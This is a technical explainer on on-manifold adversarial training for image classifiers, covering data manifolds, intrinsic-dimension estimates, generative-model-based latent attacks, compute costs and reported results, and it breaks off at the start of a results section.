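# On-manifold adversarial training: robustness from modelling the data, and what it costs

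## What is a data manifold, and when does an adversarial example lie on it?

An adversarial example is an input that looks almost the same as an ordinary one to a person but that a machine-learning model gets wrong. Researchers have studied images most. An attacker changes the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts too small to notice, and the classifier then reports a different object. On-manifold adversarial training is one proposed defence, which trains the classifier on worst-case inputs that still look like real data. It relies on a geometric assumption about where real data lie.

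### Norm-bounded attacks and the standard defence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, so each image is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. An attack adds a second list of numbers, the perturbation δ, to the image x. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give two conditions for success:

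$$\arg\max_{c'} p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here p(c′ | x+δ) is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c′, and c\* is the correct class. The condition on the left means that the classifier's top choice is wrong. The condition on the right makes the perturbation norm-bounded, meaning that its size, as measured by a norm, is at most ε. The usual norm is L∞, the largest change to any single value, and the usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The limit is a proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing, which nobody knows how to compute.

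Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. Researchers can't test every perturbation, so they run a set of strong attacks and count the images on which every attack fails. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. Robust accuracy can be zero even when clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed test images classified correctly) is high. Salvatore and colleagues report 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for a conventionally trained network.

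The most common way to find δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it both to attack networks and to train them. The attack starts from a random point within the limit ε. It then repeatedly computes how the classifier's loss (its error score on the correct label) changes with each pixel and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Whenever a step goes past ε or outside the valid pixel range, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. In experiments mostly on small greyscale images, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) ran 40 such steps from each of five random starts and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

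Standard adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues, training solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_n+\delta;\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

The classifier f has weights w, the training images are x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, and 𝓛 is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately for each image, within the valid pixel range. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack finds. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 5.39% to 50.18%, but lowered clean accuracy from 91.80% to 80.72%. Much of the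 interest in manifolds comes from the wish to avoid this drop in clean accuracy.

### The manifold hypothesis

Suppose a scan of a handwritten 7 is stored as 28 × 28 = 784 grey values. Rotating it by a few degrees or thickening the stroke changes many pixels, some of them from black to white, yet the result is still a 7 that somebody might have written. Adding a little random noise to every pixel of the original may change the image much less in total, but the result doesn't look like handwriting, because a pen doesn't leave an even speckle across the blank part of the page.

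Varying rotation and thickness across their full ranges traces out a curved two-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional space of possible images. Slant, size and the shape of the corner add more dimensions, but the total is still far below 784. Pixel noise can move an image in any direction in the 784-dimensional space, and nearly all of these directions lead off the surface.

Such a surface, in any number of dimensions, is called a manifold. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes it as a smooth object that needs only d coordinates near any of its points, although it sits in a larger space of p dimensions. Here d is the intrinsic dimension and p is the ambient dimension. At each point, a flat d-dimensional space called the tangent space touches the manifold as a sheet of card touches a globe. Small steps within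 the tangent space stay close to the manifold, and steps perpendicular to it leave the manifold. On a rolled-up carpet, two points on neighbouring layers are close in a straight line but far apart along the carpet. A norm measures only the straight-line distance, so we cannot tell directly from a bound on the norm how far an input has moved along the data.

The manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near a manifold of low intrinsic dimension. The data may occupy several separate parts, which can differ in dimension. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) draws handwritten 1s as a curve, since they vary mainly in tilt, and 8s as a surface, since their proportions vary too. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites evidence that image classes occupy separate manifolds with different dimensions,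 and calls the validity of the general hypothesis a matter of debate. According to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), real images concentrate near a manifold rather than exactly on it, and low dimension remains an "empirical and conjectural premise".

### How low is the dimension of image data?

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two informal arguments from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. The first is that pixels drawn at random almost never form a meaningful picture, so real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images. The second is that small adjustments of contrast or brightness turn any real image into similar ones, so that part has some continuity. These arguments make a manifold plausible but don't give its dimension.

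To measure it, Pope and colleagues looked at distances between neighbouring images. On a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside. On a surface the number quadruples, and in d dimensions it grows by a factor of 2ᵈ. The same reasoning yields an estimate at each image x:

$$\hat d(x) = \frac{k-1}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

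Here r₁ is the distance from x to its nearest neighbour, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on up to the k-th. In high dimensions the neighbours are all at almost the same distance, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and dividing by their sum gives a large number. The method gave a dimension between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image at the usual resolution. Pope and colleagues checked it on dog pictures from an image generator, letting only ten of its inputs vary, and the estimates settled around ten.

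That check covers low dimensions, and the method does worse in high ones. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, built synthetic images with 100 degrees of freedom, and the neighbour-distance estimate came out between 34 and 40. It fell short because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the dimension. Their method instead uses a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the network's corrections point straight back towards the surface. The number of independent directions among many such corrections gives the number of dimensions perpendicular to the manifold, and subtracting that from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. For the synthetic images, this method estimated 98 and 100. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, its estimates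 ranged from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9.

*Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) gives newer dimension estimates by comparing the distances and angles between neighbouring images with those in simulated samples of known dimension.

| Data | Values per image | Pope and colleagues, whole dataset | Huang and colleagues, two classes each | Stanczuk and colleagues, per digit |
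|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 | 14–20 | 66–152 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 | 16–34 | – |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 | 21–59 | – |

For MNIST, the highest estimate is about twenty times the lowest. The estimates also depend on how the images are prepared. When Huang and colleagues evened out the contrast of ImageNet's koala pictures, one of their estimates rose from 24.9 to 72.2. No single number in the table deserves much confidence, but all of them are far below the ambient dimension. Even 152 is less than a fifth of 784. Pope and colleagues themselves raise the more basic doubt that a dataset may not resemble a sample from a manifold at all. The estimators assume that it does, so low estimates are consistent with the manifold hypothesis but don't test it.

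### Generative models as approximate manifolds

The manifold of handwritten 7s has no known equation, so researchers usually approximate it with a generative model, a network that produces new samples resembling its training data. In the simplest case, a decoder turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image. If the code has ten entries, the decoder's possible outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions, and changing the entries moves the output along that surface. To sample a new image, one draws a random code from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and decodes it.

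A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder, which compresses an image to a code. The two networks are trained together so that decoding an encoded image roughly restores it, and a further term in the loss keeps the codes close to the Gaussian. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder, called the generator, against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. The basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for a given image requires a separate procedure called inversion. Stutz and colleagues used a hybrid, the VAE-GAN, with codes of ten numbers. If the higher estimates of dimension for handwritten digits are right, ten numbers leave out much of the real variation.

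Diffusion models add progressively larger amounts of Gaussian noise to data and learn to reverse the process (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*). To generate an image, they start from pure noise and remove it over many steps. The starting noise has as many entries as the image, so a plain diffusion model has no short latent code. Latent diffusion models get one by running the process on the compressed codes of a separately trained autoencoder.

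### When is an adversarial example on the manifold?

Stutz and colleagues start from a data distribution p, which covers both images and their labels. An on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is a perturbed version x̃ such that

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

The classifier f gives the wrong answer on x̃ although y is still the most probable label. Here p(y | x̃) is the true posterior, the share of times that y is the right label when exactly this image turns up in the world. The formula excludes images off the manifold without a separate condition, because they have zero probability under p and the data distribution therefore assigns them no posterior. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary norm-bounded adversarial examples leave the manifold, so most of them don't meet this definition.

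The label condition separates a classifier's errors from its correct answers. Suppose an attack starts from a handwritten 5 and gradually closes its lower loop. While the image is still an odd-looking 5, a classifier that reads it as a 6 is wrong. Once the image has become a 6, that reading is correct, and training on the image with the label 5 would teach the classifier to make a mistake.

Whether robustness and accuracy conflict depends partly on which perturbed inputs count as adversarial examples. Tsipras and colleagues used a constructed dataset to argue that a classifier cannot be both robust and accurate. Stutz and colleagues object that the attacks on this dataset may change an input's true label, and they don't count such inputs as adversarial examples.

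This condition is hard to check because it refers to the true posterior, which is unknown and is what the classifier is meant to approximate. Anyone who could compute it would use it to classify images and wouldn't need the defence. For norm-bounded attacks, a small ε offers some protection against changing the true class, since a change of eight brightness levels rarely turns one object into another. Moving along the manifold offers no such protection, because a small change in the code can alter many pixels by a lot. People could judge individual images, but adversarial training generates new ones throughout, up to 800,000 for 20 passes over 40,000 training images.

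Researchers rely on the generative model to keep an adversarial example in its original class. Stutz and colleagues train a separate VAE-GAN for each class and limit how far the latent code may move, so an attack on a 5 only explores images that the decoder for 5s can produce. Xiao and colleagues instead give the generative model the label as an additional input. Both methods assume that a decoder trained on 5s produces only 5s, but its training doesn't guarantee this. It may produce a shape halfway between two real 5s that most people would read as a 6, or as no digit at all. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some of their examples, including a misshapen letter A, are not strictly on the true manifold, and that their generated images of faces are poor.

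They also built FONTS, a dataset whose manifold is known. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces, so the exact settings and letter are known for every image. This avoids the error of approximating the manifold. Some labels may still be ambiguous, though, because the rotations go up to 90 degrees and a capital I with serifs looks much like an H when turned on its side. On ordinary datasets, an "on-manifold" example is in practice one that lies on the generative model's surface and whose label the researchers presume is unchanged.

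On-manifold adversarial training keeps the min-max form of standard adversarial training but searches over the latent code instead of the pixels, so the classifier trains on the hardest images that the decoder can generate near each training image. The hope is that this will preserve clean accuracy, and perhaps improve it, because the classifier could plausibly encounter these images in use. It is also hoped to protect against attacks not used in training, since a classifier that was right everywhere on the manifold would have no errors there for any attack to exploit.

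## How is on-manifold adversarial training carried out, and what does each step cost?

Stutz and colleagues rewrite the min-max problem of standard adversarial training so that the attack changes the latent code:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta);\, w),\, y_n\big)$$

Here zₙ is the latent code of the training image xₙ, and dec is the decoder. The attack now searches for ζ, a change to the code, and the latent budget η limits how much each entry can change. The classifier f, its weights w, the labels yₙ and the loss 𝓛 are defined as before.

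Before training the classifier, researchers fit a generative model and find the latent code of every training image, which they only need to do once. Then, for each batch of images, they search near the codes for the images with the highest loss and update the classifier on those images. They repeat this search from scratch every time an image comes up in training.

### Fitting the generative model

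The generative model has to cover the training data and keep the classes apart. Stutz and colleagues train a separate VAE-GAN for each class, combining the losses of a VAE and a GAN. A weight λ sets how much the pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction counts relative to the other losses.

The weight λ needs tuning, sometimes separately for each class. On EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST, a value of 2.5 worked for most digits, but the digit 1 needed 5.6 and the digit 8 needed 2.25.

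Fitting these models can take more computation than training the classifier normally. The classifiers trained for 20 passes over at most 40,000 images, while the VAE-GANs trained for 30 passes on EMNIST and 60 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The VAE-GANs' convolutional layers also had four times as many channels (parallel feature maps) as the classifier's. Computation in a convolutional layer grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so quadrupling both takes about sixteen times as much computation.

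In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) used more varied photographs. They trained a single StyleGAN, a GAN that produces fairly realistic images, on 69,480 ImageNet pictures from ten broad classes. A shared model learns from the whole dataset, instead of the roughly one tenth available to each of ten class models, but nothing in it separates the classes. Xiao and colleagues keep the shared training and add some separation by giving the generative model the label as an extra input.

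The fitted model then stays fixed. It needs no labels beyond those the classifier already uses, but it must remain in memory while the classifier trains.

### Finding the latent code of each image

A model with an encoder makes inversion cheap, since one forward pass gives z = enc(x). For a GAN, researchers usually search for the code by gradient descent. Lin and colleagues solve, for each image,

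$$z_n = \arg\min_{z}\ \mathrm{LPIPS}\big(\mathrm{dec}(z),\, x_n\big) + \|\mathrm{dec}(z)-x_n\|_1$$

LPIPS is a perceptual distance that compares the activations two images produce in a pretrained vision network. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. For example, shifting a patch of grass by one pixel leaves the picture looking the same and the LPIPS distance small, but produces a large pixel difference. The second term is a pixel difference, which keeps colours and positions close to the original. Lin and colleagues run the search in an extended version of StyleGAN's latent space because images are easier to embed there.

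Every step of this descent needs a forward and a backward pass through the generator and through the network behind LPIPS. Researchers can save the codes, so they only have to invert each image once, but the total computation may still be large. Lin and colleagues later trained their classifiers for up to 20 passes, with five search steps per image in each pass, or up to 100 steps per image in total. Inverting an image in 100 steps would take as much generator computation as all its adversarial searches over 20 passes. Stutz and colleagues used 100 steps on FONTS, their dataset of transformed letters, where they already knew the typeface and the letter and had to recover only the transformation, which is far less than must be recovered from a photograph.

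Storage is a minor matter when codes are short. Ten numbers for each of EMNIST's 240,000 training images take up about 10 megabytes.

Inversion rarely reproduces an image exactly, which is a problem for any experiment that assumes the data lie on the manifold. Lin and colleagues removed the mismatch by replacing each photograph with its reconstruction, so every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, lies exactly on the generator's manifold. This satisfies the experiment's assumption but doesn't solve the practical problem, because a deployed classifier receives photographs, not reconstructions.

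### Searching the latent code and choosing η

The search is PGD with a decoder in front of the classifier. Each step backpropagates the loss through the classifier and the decoder to the latent code, then changes the code instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues take 40 steps, and Lin and colleagues take five.

Choosing the latent limit η is harder than choosing the pixel limit ε because latent codes have no common unit, whereas eight brightness levels mean roughly the same thing on any photograph. Multiplying every code by ten and dividing the decoder's first-layer weights by ten would leave the images unchanged, but η would have to be ten times as large to allow the same changes. Even within one model, a step of a given size may change one image a lot and another hardly at all.

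Stutz and colleagues set η to 0.3 for their class-specific models. The codes roughly follow a standard Gaussian, so each of the ten entries can shift by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They also kept every entry between −2 and 2, where most values of a standard Gaussian fall. For a VAE-GAN shared by all classes, they lowered η to 0.1 because a larger shift could more easily change the class. Lin and colleagues used 0.02 with StyleGAN. We can't tell from these values which search allowed the biggest changes, since each applies to a different code.

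The classifier learns little when η is very small, because the decoded images are almost identical to the originals. A large η produces images of another class. The most direct way to check a choice of η is to decode latent codes at the edge of the budget and look at the images.

Some adversarial search seems necessary, but a short one may be enough. Stutz and colleagues tried stopping the search as soon as the predicted label changed, and this made little difference to the trained classifier's accuracy. Random changes to the code, without any search, were not effective.

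### The cost of one update

Let Cf be the cost of one forward and backward pass through the classifier, and Cg the cost of one forward and backward pass through the generative model. Standard adversarial training with K attack steps runs the classifier K times to find the perturbation and once more to update the weights:

$$K \cdot C_f + C_f$$

On-manifold adversarial training runs the classifier and the generator at every attack step:

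$$K\,(C_f + C_g) + C_f$$

The second formula leaves out the final decoding of the finished code, a single forward pass through the generator. Dividing the second formula by the first gives

$$1 + \frac{K}{K+1}\cdot\frac{C_g}{C_f}$$

For large K the ratio approaches 1 + Cg/Cf, so the extra compute depends mostly on how much the generator needs relative to the classifier. Taking fewer steps reduces the compute for both methods but does not close the gap between them.

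For example, if K = 5 and the generator takes three times as much compute as the classifier (Cf = 1, Cg = 3), standard adversarial training takes 5 + 1 = 6 units of compute per update. On-manifold adversarial training takes 5 × 4 + 1 = 21 units, or 3.5 times as much. The generator's factor was probably higher than three in the VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues, which had four times as many channels as the classifier.

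Diffusion models take far more computation to search. A GAN or VAE decodes a code in one pass, but a diffusion model applies its denoising network T times in a row, and the search must backpropagate through all T applications. If one application takes Cd units of computation, then Cg = T · Cd. The table below uses Cd = 3 and adds the computation for running both a pixel search and a latent search in every update, a combination that Lin and colleagues propose.

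| Training method (illustration, K = 5) | Cg | Units per update | Relative to standard adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 1 | 0.17 |
| Standard adversarial training | – | 6 | 1 |
| On-manifold, GAN or VAE | 3 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Pixel search and latent search together | 3 | 27 | 4.5 |
| On-manifold, diffusion model with 50 steps | 150 | 756 | 126 |
| On-manifold, diffusion model with 1,000 steps | 3,000 | 15,006 | 2,501 |

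Memory use grows for the same reason. Computing a gradient normally means keeping the intermediate results of every layer on the path from the code to the loss. That path includes the classifier and either a GAN's generator or, for a diffusion model, T passes through the denoising network. With a diffusion model, one can store only the partly denoised image after each step and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This keeps memory close to what a single step uses but adds roughly another forward pass through the whole chain.

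Using fewer denoising steps reduces the computation, and theory suggests this may be possible for data with low intrinsic dimension. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reviews proofs that, with suitable settings, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the intrinsic dimension rather than the number of pixels. The proofs only establish this scaling, so they don't give the number of steps a particular dataset needs. A plain diffusion model also has no low-dimensional latent code, so the search for adversarial examples covers a space with as many dimensions as the pixel space.

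### Why the method needs so much data

The search follows the generator's surface, so the training examples are only as good as that surface. In *Minimax Manifold Estimation*, Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2010) studied how quickly an estimated manifold approaches the true one as the number of samples n grows. They measured the error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the smallest distance h such that every point on either manifold lies within h of the other manifold. Missing pieces and spurious pieces therefore both count as errors.

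They proved that, for the hardest manifold in a broad class, the best possible method has an expected error that shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

Here d is the intrinsic dimension, which appears in the exponent of the rate. The number of pixels doesn't appear in the rate. With d = 10, the error shrinks as n to the power −1/6, so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples. Someone with 1,000 images of a digit would need 64,000 to halve the error and about 4 million to halve it again. With d = 26, the top of the range that Pope and colleagues estimated for CIFAR-10, halving the error takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many samples. Starting from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that would be more than 800 million.

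The same rate can be used to estimate how much the error grows when each class gets its own generator. Splitting a dataset into ten equal classes leaves each generator with a tenth of the samples, which makes the error about 1.5 times as large when d = 10, if the class manifolds have the same dimension and are equally hard to estimate.

The result assumes favourable conditions: the manifold is smooth and has no edges, no two parts of it come too close together, and noise moves samples only perpendicular to it. Genovese and colleagues describe the method that reaches the optimal rate as impractical. They also give a simple method, but its proven error bound shrinks only as n to the power −1/D, apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of samples and D is the ambient dimension. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving that bound would take about 2⁷⁸⁴ times as much data.

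Later work relaxes some of these conditions and tightens the rates. Aamari and Levrard (2017), in *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space, and Curvature Estimation*, show that smoother manifolds are easier to estimate. If the manifold is smooth to order k (roughly, it has k bounded derivatives) and the data has little or no noise, the error can shrink as n to the power −k/d. With d = 10 and k = 3, halving the error takes about ten times as much data.

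A manifold's tangent directions are harder to learn than its position. In the same setting, the error in the estimated tangent spaces shrinks only as n to the power −(k−1)/d, and halving it takes 32 times the data. On-manifold adversarial training depends on these directions because the search moves along the surface. If a generator's surface passes close to a training image but at the wrong angle, the search leaves the true manifold within a few steps.

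Aamari and Levrard also prove that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the tangent space if different parts of the manifold may come arbitrarily close together. Where two parts nearly meet, a few samples aren't enough to tell which part each sample belongs to. For example, a 5 whose lower loop is almost closed lies close to the 6s. A classifier is also most likely to make mistakes in these regions.

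A boundary also slows the estimation. According to *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021), the error shrinks as n to the power −2/(d+1) for a manifold with a boundary and as n to the power −2/d for one without, again up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, halving the error takes about 45 times the data with a boundary and 32 times without one. Real data often have boundaries, as in FONTS, where the letters turn by at most 90 degrees in either direction.

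Many optimal methods also require facts about the data that nobody has in practice, such as bounds on how densely the samples cover the manifold. *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* (Divol, 2020) gives a method that sets its parameter from the data and still reaches the optimal rate for one standard class of manifolds.

Neural generative models are not the estimators in these proofs, but similar rates exist for diffusion models. Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, bound the Wasserstein distance between generated and real data, which is the average distance that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound shrinks as

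$$n^{-(\beta+1)/(d+2\beta)}$$

where β measures how smoothly the data spread over the manifold. With β = 1 the exponent is −2/(d+2), the same as in the result of Genovese and colleagues, so at d = 10 halving the bound again takes 64 times the data. The number of pixels still enters through a multiplying factor. Fu and colleagues reduce this factor to a power of D, where one earlier bound for curved manifolds had a factor exponential in D. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) proves rates that depend on an intrinsic dimension without assuming a smooth manifold.

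A small Wasserstein distance is a weaker assurance than a small Hausdorff distance because it is an average, which can be small even when the model misses a rare kind of image entirely. All these rates are for the hardest case in a class, so a particular image dataset may be much easier. They also describe how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is at the start. They do explain why a modest increase in data can't be expected to fix a poor generator when the intrinsic dimension is in the tens.

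### What goes wrong with a poor generator

The decoder may produce images that don't look like real data, such as the misshapen letters and poor faces from the models of Stutz and colleagues. The search may make this worse because it maximizes the classifier's loss, which is likely to be high on distorted images. It may therefore drift towards places where the decoder works badly, so a generator whose random samples look fine could still yield poor adversarial examples. The classifier then learns to handle images that won't occur in use, and the benefit for real images shrinks.

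A generator can also leave out whole variants of the data, known as missing modes. Suppose a decoder for handwritten 7s produces only 7s without a crossbar. Inverting a crossed 7 then returns the nearest plain 7, and the search explores the area around it, so the classifier gets no adversarial examples with a crossbar. Mixing ordinary training images into each batch, as Stutz and colleagues do in equal proportion, keeps the crossed 7s in the training set but doesn't teach the classifier how they vary.

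Decoded images that change class but keep their old label do the most direct harm, because they teach the classifier wrong answers. Stutz and colleagues tested this by replacing their class-specific models with one VAE-GAN for all classes. Even with the smaller budget of 0.1, some decoded images crossed into another class. On FONTS and EMNIST, the resulting classifiers were slightly less accurate than normally trained ones, whereas class-specific models had improved accuracy. This is good evidence that separating the classes matters, because the training strategy was otherwise the same. A generator can therefore produce realistic images and still be unsuitable for this training.

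### An early version: the Robust Manifold Defense

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, proposed an early form of the method that doesn't need inversion. Their search looks for two latent codes, z and z′, whose decoded images are close together but receive very different outputs from the classifier. Training solves

$$\min_{w}\ \mu \max_{z,\,z'} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z)),\, f(\mathrm{dec}(z'))\big) + \frac{1-\mu}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

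subject to

$$\|\mathrm{dec}(z)-\mathrm{dec}(z')\|_2 \le 2r + 2\varepsilon$$

The second term in the objective is the ordinary training loss, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term compares the classifier's two outputs with each other, so the pair needs no label and doesn't have to start from a training image. The number ε is the size of the perturbations to defend against, measured here by the straight-line (L2) distance. The number r is the largest distance from a real image to the generator's surface. (Jalal and colleagues write η for it, but it is a distance between images and not a latent budget.)

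The limit 2r + 2ε comes from adding distances. A real image x lies within r of some decoded image. A perturbed version x′ lies within ε of x, and so within r + ε of some decoded image. The path from the first decoded image through x and x′ to the second is therefore at most r + ε + (r + ε) long. So if a real image has a harmful perturbation of size ε, there should also be a pair of decoded images within the limit on which the classifier's outputs differ. Removing all such pairs would protect the real images too. This argument holds only if the classifier treats a real image and its nearest decoded image alike, and if the search finds every bad pair, which gradient methods can't guarantee.

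The formula also shows how the method depends on the generator. A poor generator has a large r, so the two decoded images can differ more. The classifier then has to give similar outputs to images that may belong to different classes. Jalal and colleagues warn that this could make the classifier "overly defensive" and less robust on real images, and they say the main limitation of their approach is that it needs a good generative model.

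Their experiment on MNIST used the latent search sparingly. They started from a classifier already trained with standard adversarial training against perturbations of L2 size up to 1.5. In each cycle, they used 500 updates to find 50 pairs of codes, took one training step on those pairs, and then ran five more passes of standard adversarial training. They repeated the cycle about ten times. Under the illustrative compute figures above, the latent searches would account for less than 2% of the added computation.

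Robust accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack rose from 89.93% to 96.26%, but the cause is unclear. Jalal and colleagues suppose that the pairs push the classifier out of its current solution, so that further standard training settles in a better one. Other disturbances of the weights might do the same, and a comparison with random ones would help to separate the explanations. When the permitted perturbation grew from 1.5 to 2.5, robust accuracy fell only to 95.21%, whereas the starting classifier's fell to 76.09%. This small drop can mean real robustness, but it can also mean that PGD is getting poor gradients and that another attack would do better.

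A variant of the same objective was used to train a classifier of male and female faces on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The search often found pairs that mixed features of both classes, for example through a trace of facial hair. After 10,000 training iterations, the search still produced pairs with different classifications 22% of the time. This may be reasonable for borderline faces, where a small change can alter the right answer.

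*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) built on the formulation to train classifiers against natural changes in images rather than adversarial attacks. It also uses generative models to represent those changes.

### Training on the manifold or projecting onto it

Generative models can also filter inputs at test time. Defense-GAN (2018) leaves the classifier's training unchanged. It searches for the latent code whose decoded image is closest to the input, then gives the classifier that decoded image instead. The idea is that the generator can't reproduce an off-manifold perturbation, so the decoded image won't contain it. Diffusion purification adds some noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation disappears along with the noise.

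On-manifold adversarial training uses the generative model only during training, and afterwards images go straight to the classifier, whereas a projection defence runs the generative model for every prediction. In the original settings of Defense-GAN, as Jalal and colleagues report them, each image takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starts, for a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the generator before classification.

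Later evaluations with stronger attacks found lower robust accuracy than first claimed for both kinds of projection. For Defense-GAN on MNIST, the figure fell from 96% to 55% and then, under the latent-space attack of Jalal and colleagues, to 3%. Their attack searches the generator's outputs for an image that is close to the original but misclassified. Projection barely changes such an image, because the image is already on the generator's surface. A projection defence therefore needs a classifier that correctly classifies images on that surface, which ordinary training doesn't provide.

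Projection also makes robustness harder to measure. It searches for the nearest code before the input reaches the classifier, and PGD can't easily compute a gradient through that search, so a weak attack may fail even if the classifier isn't robust. On-manifold adversarial training produces an ordinary network whose gradients anyone with access to the weights can compute. But without a projection step, off-manifold perturbations reach the classifier unchanged.

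## What does it improve, and what does it leave undefended?

On-manifold adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool with images from the generator it trained on, but gives almost no protection against small pixel perturbations. This weakness appears in all three main studies, but their results on clean accuracy differ. Clean accuracy rose in the studies by Stutz and colleagues and Lin and colleagues, but fell sharply on CIFAR-10 in the study by Xiao and colleagues.

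### Accuracy with few training images

Stutz and colleagues tested whether the method helps a classifier generalize, meaning that it labels new images correctly after training on a limited number of examples. They varied the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, trained five small convolutional networks at each size and averaged the results. They did this for letters in FONTS, handwritten digits in EMNIST, clothing in Fashion-MNIST and faces in CelebA, where the classifier had to tell men from women.

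On FONTS, where the search could use the true manifold, on-manifold training brought the test error (the share of unperturbed test images that the classifier gets wrong) well below that of normal training. The gain was greatest when there were few training images. This makes sense because 250 images are only about 25 per letter, so most angles and sizes are missing, and the search supplies the ones that the classifier handles worst. A set of 40,000 images already covers many angles and sizes, so the search adds less.

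The gain remained when Stutz and colleagues replaced the true manifold of FONTS with class-specific VAE-GANs. It was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and smaller again on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. They plot the test errors without listing them, so the order of the gains is clearer than their size.

They attribute this order to some manifolds being harder to model than others. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as how many mistakes a normal classifier leaves to correct, so the order alone is weak evidence. Comparisons within one dataset are more convincing. On FONTS and EMNIST, the gain vanished when a single VAE-GAN had to cover all the classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain returned when the search used known transformations such as rotation instead of a VAE-GAN. The classifier could therefore still improve, and the VAE-GAN was probably limiting the gain.

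When the classifier has few training images, some of the gain may come from data it was not directly trained on. Stutz and colleagues do not state how many images they used to fit the VAE-GANs. If they used all 240,000 training images of EMNIST, a classifier trained on 250 of them also learned indirectly from the rest. Someone with only 250 images in total would get a much worse generator and perhaps no gain. The FONTS experiment with the true manifold has the same problem, because the program that draws the letters specifies exactly how they vary.

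Stutz and colleagues also attacked the trained classifiers and measured the attack success rate, here the share of correctly classified test images that an attack turns into errors. As the training set grew, both the test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell. They conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could turn up in the data, so misclassifying it is an ordinary mistake.

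The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed as the test error fell. For multi-layer perceptrons, it stayed close to 100%. On-manifold training therefore made classifiers more accurate without making them more or less robust to pixel perturbations. Standard adversarial training did make them more robust, but on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many training images to match the accuracy of normal training.

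### Photographs that lie exactly on the manifold

When on-manifold training brings little gain on ordinary images, the cause may be either the method or the generator. Lin and colleagues removed this ambiguity by building On-Manifold ImageNet, a dataset of 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images reconstructed with StyleGAN, so that the latent search explores the true manifold.

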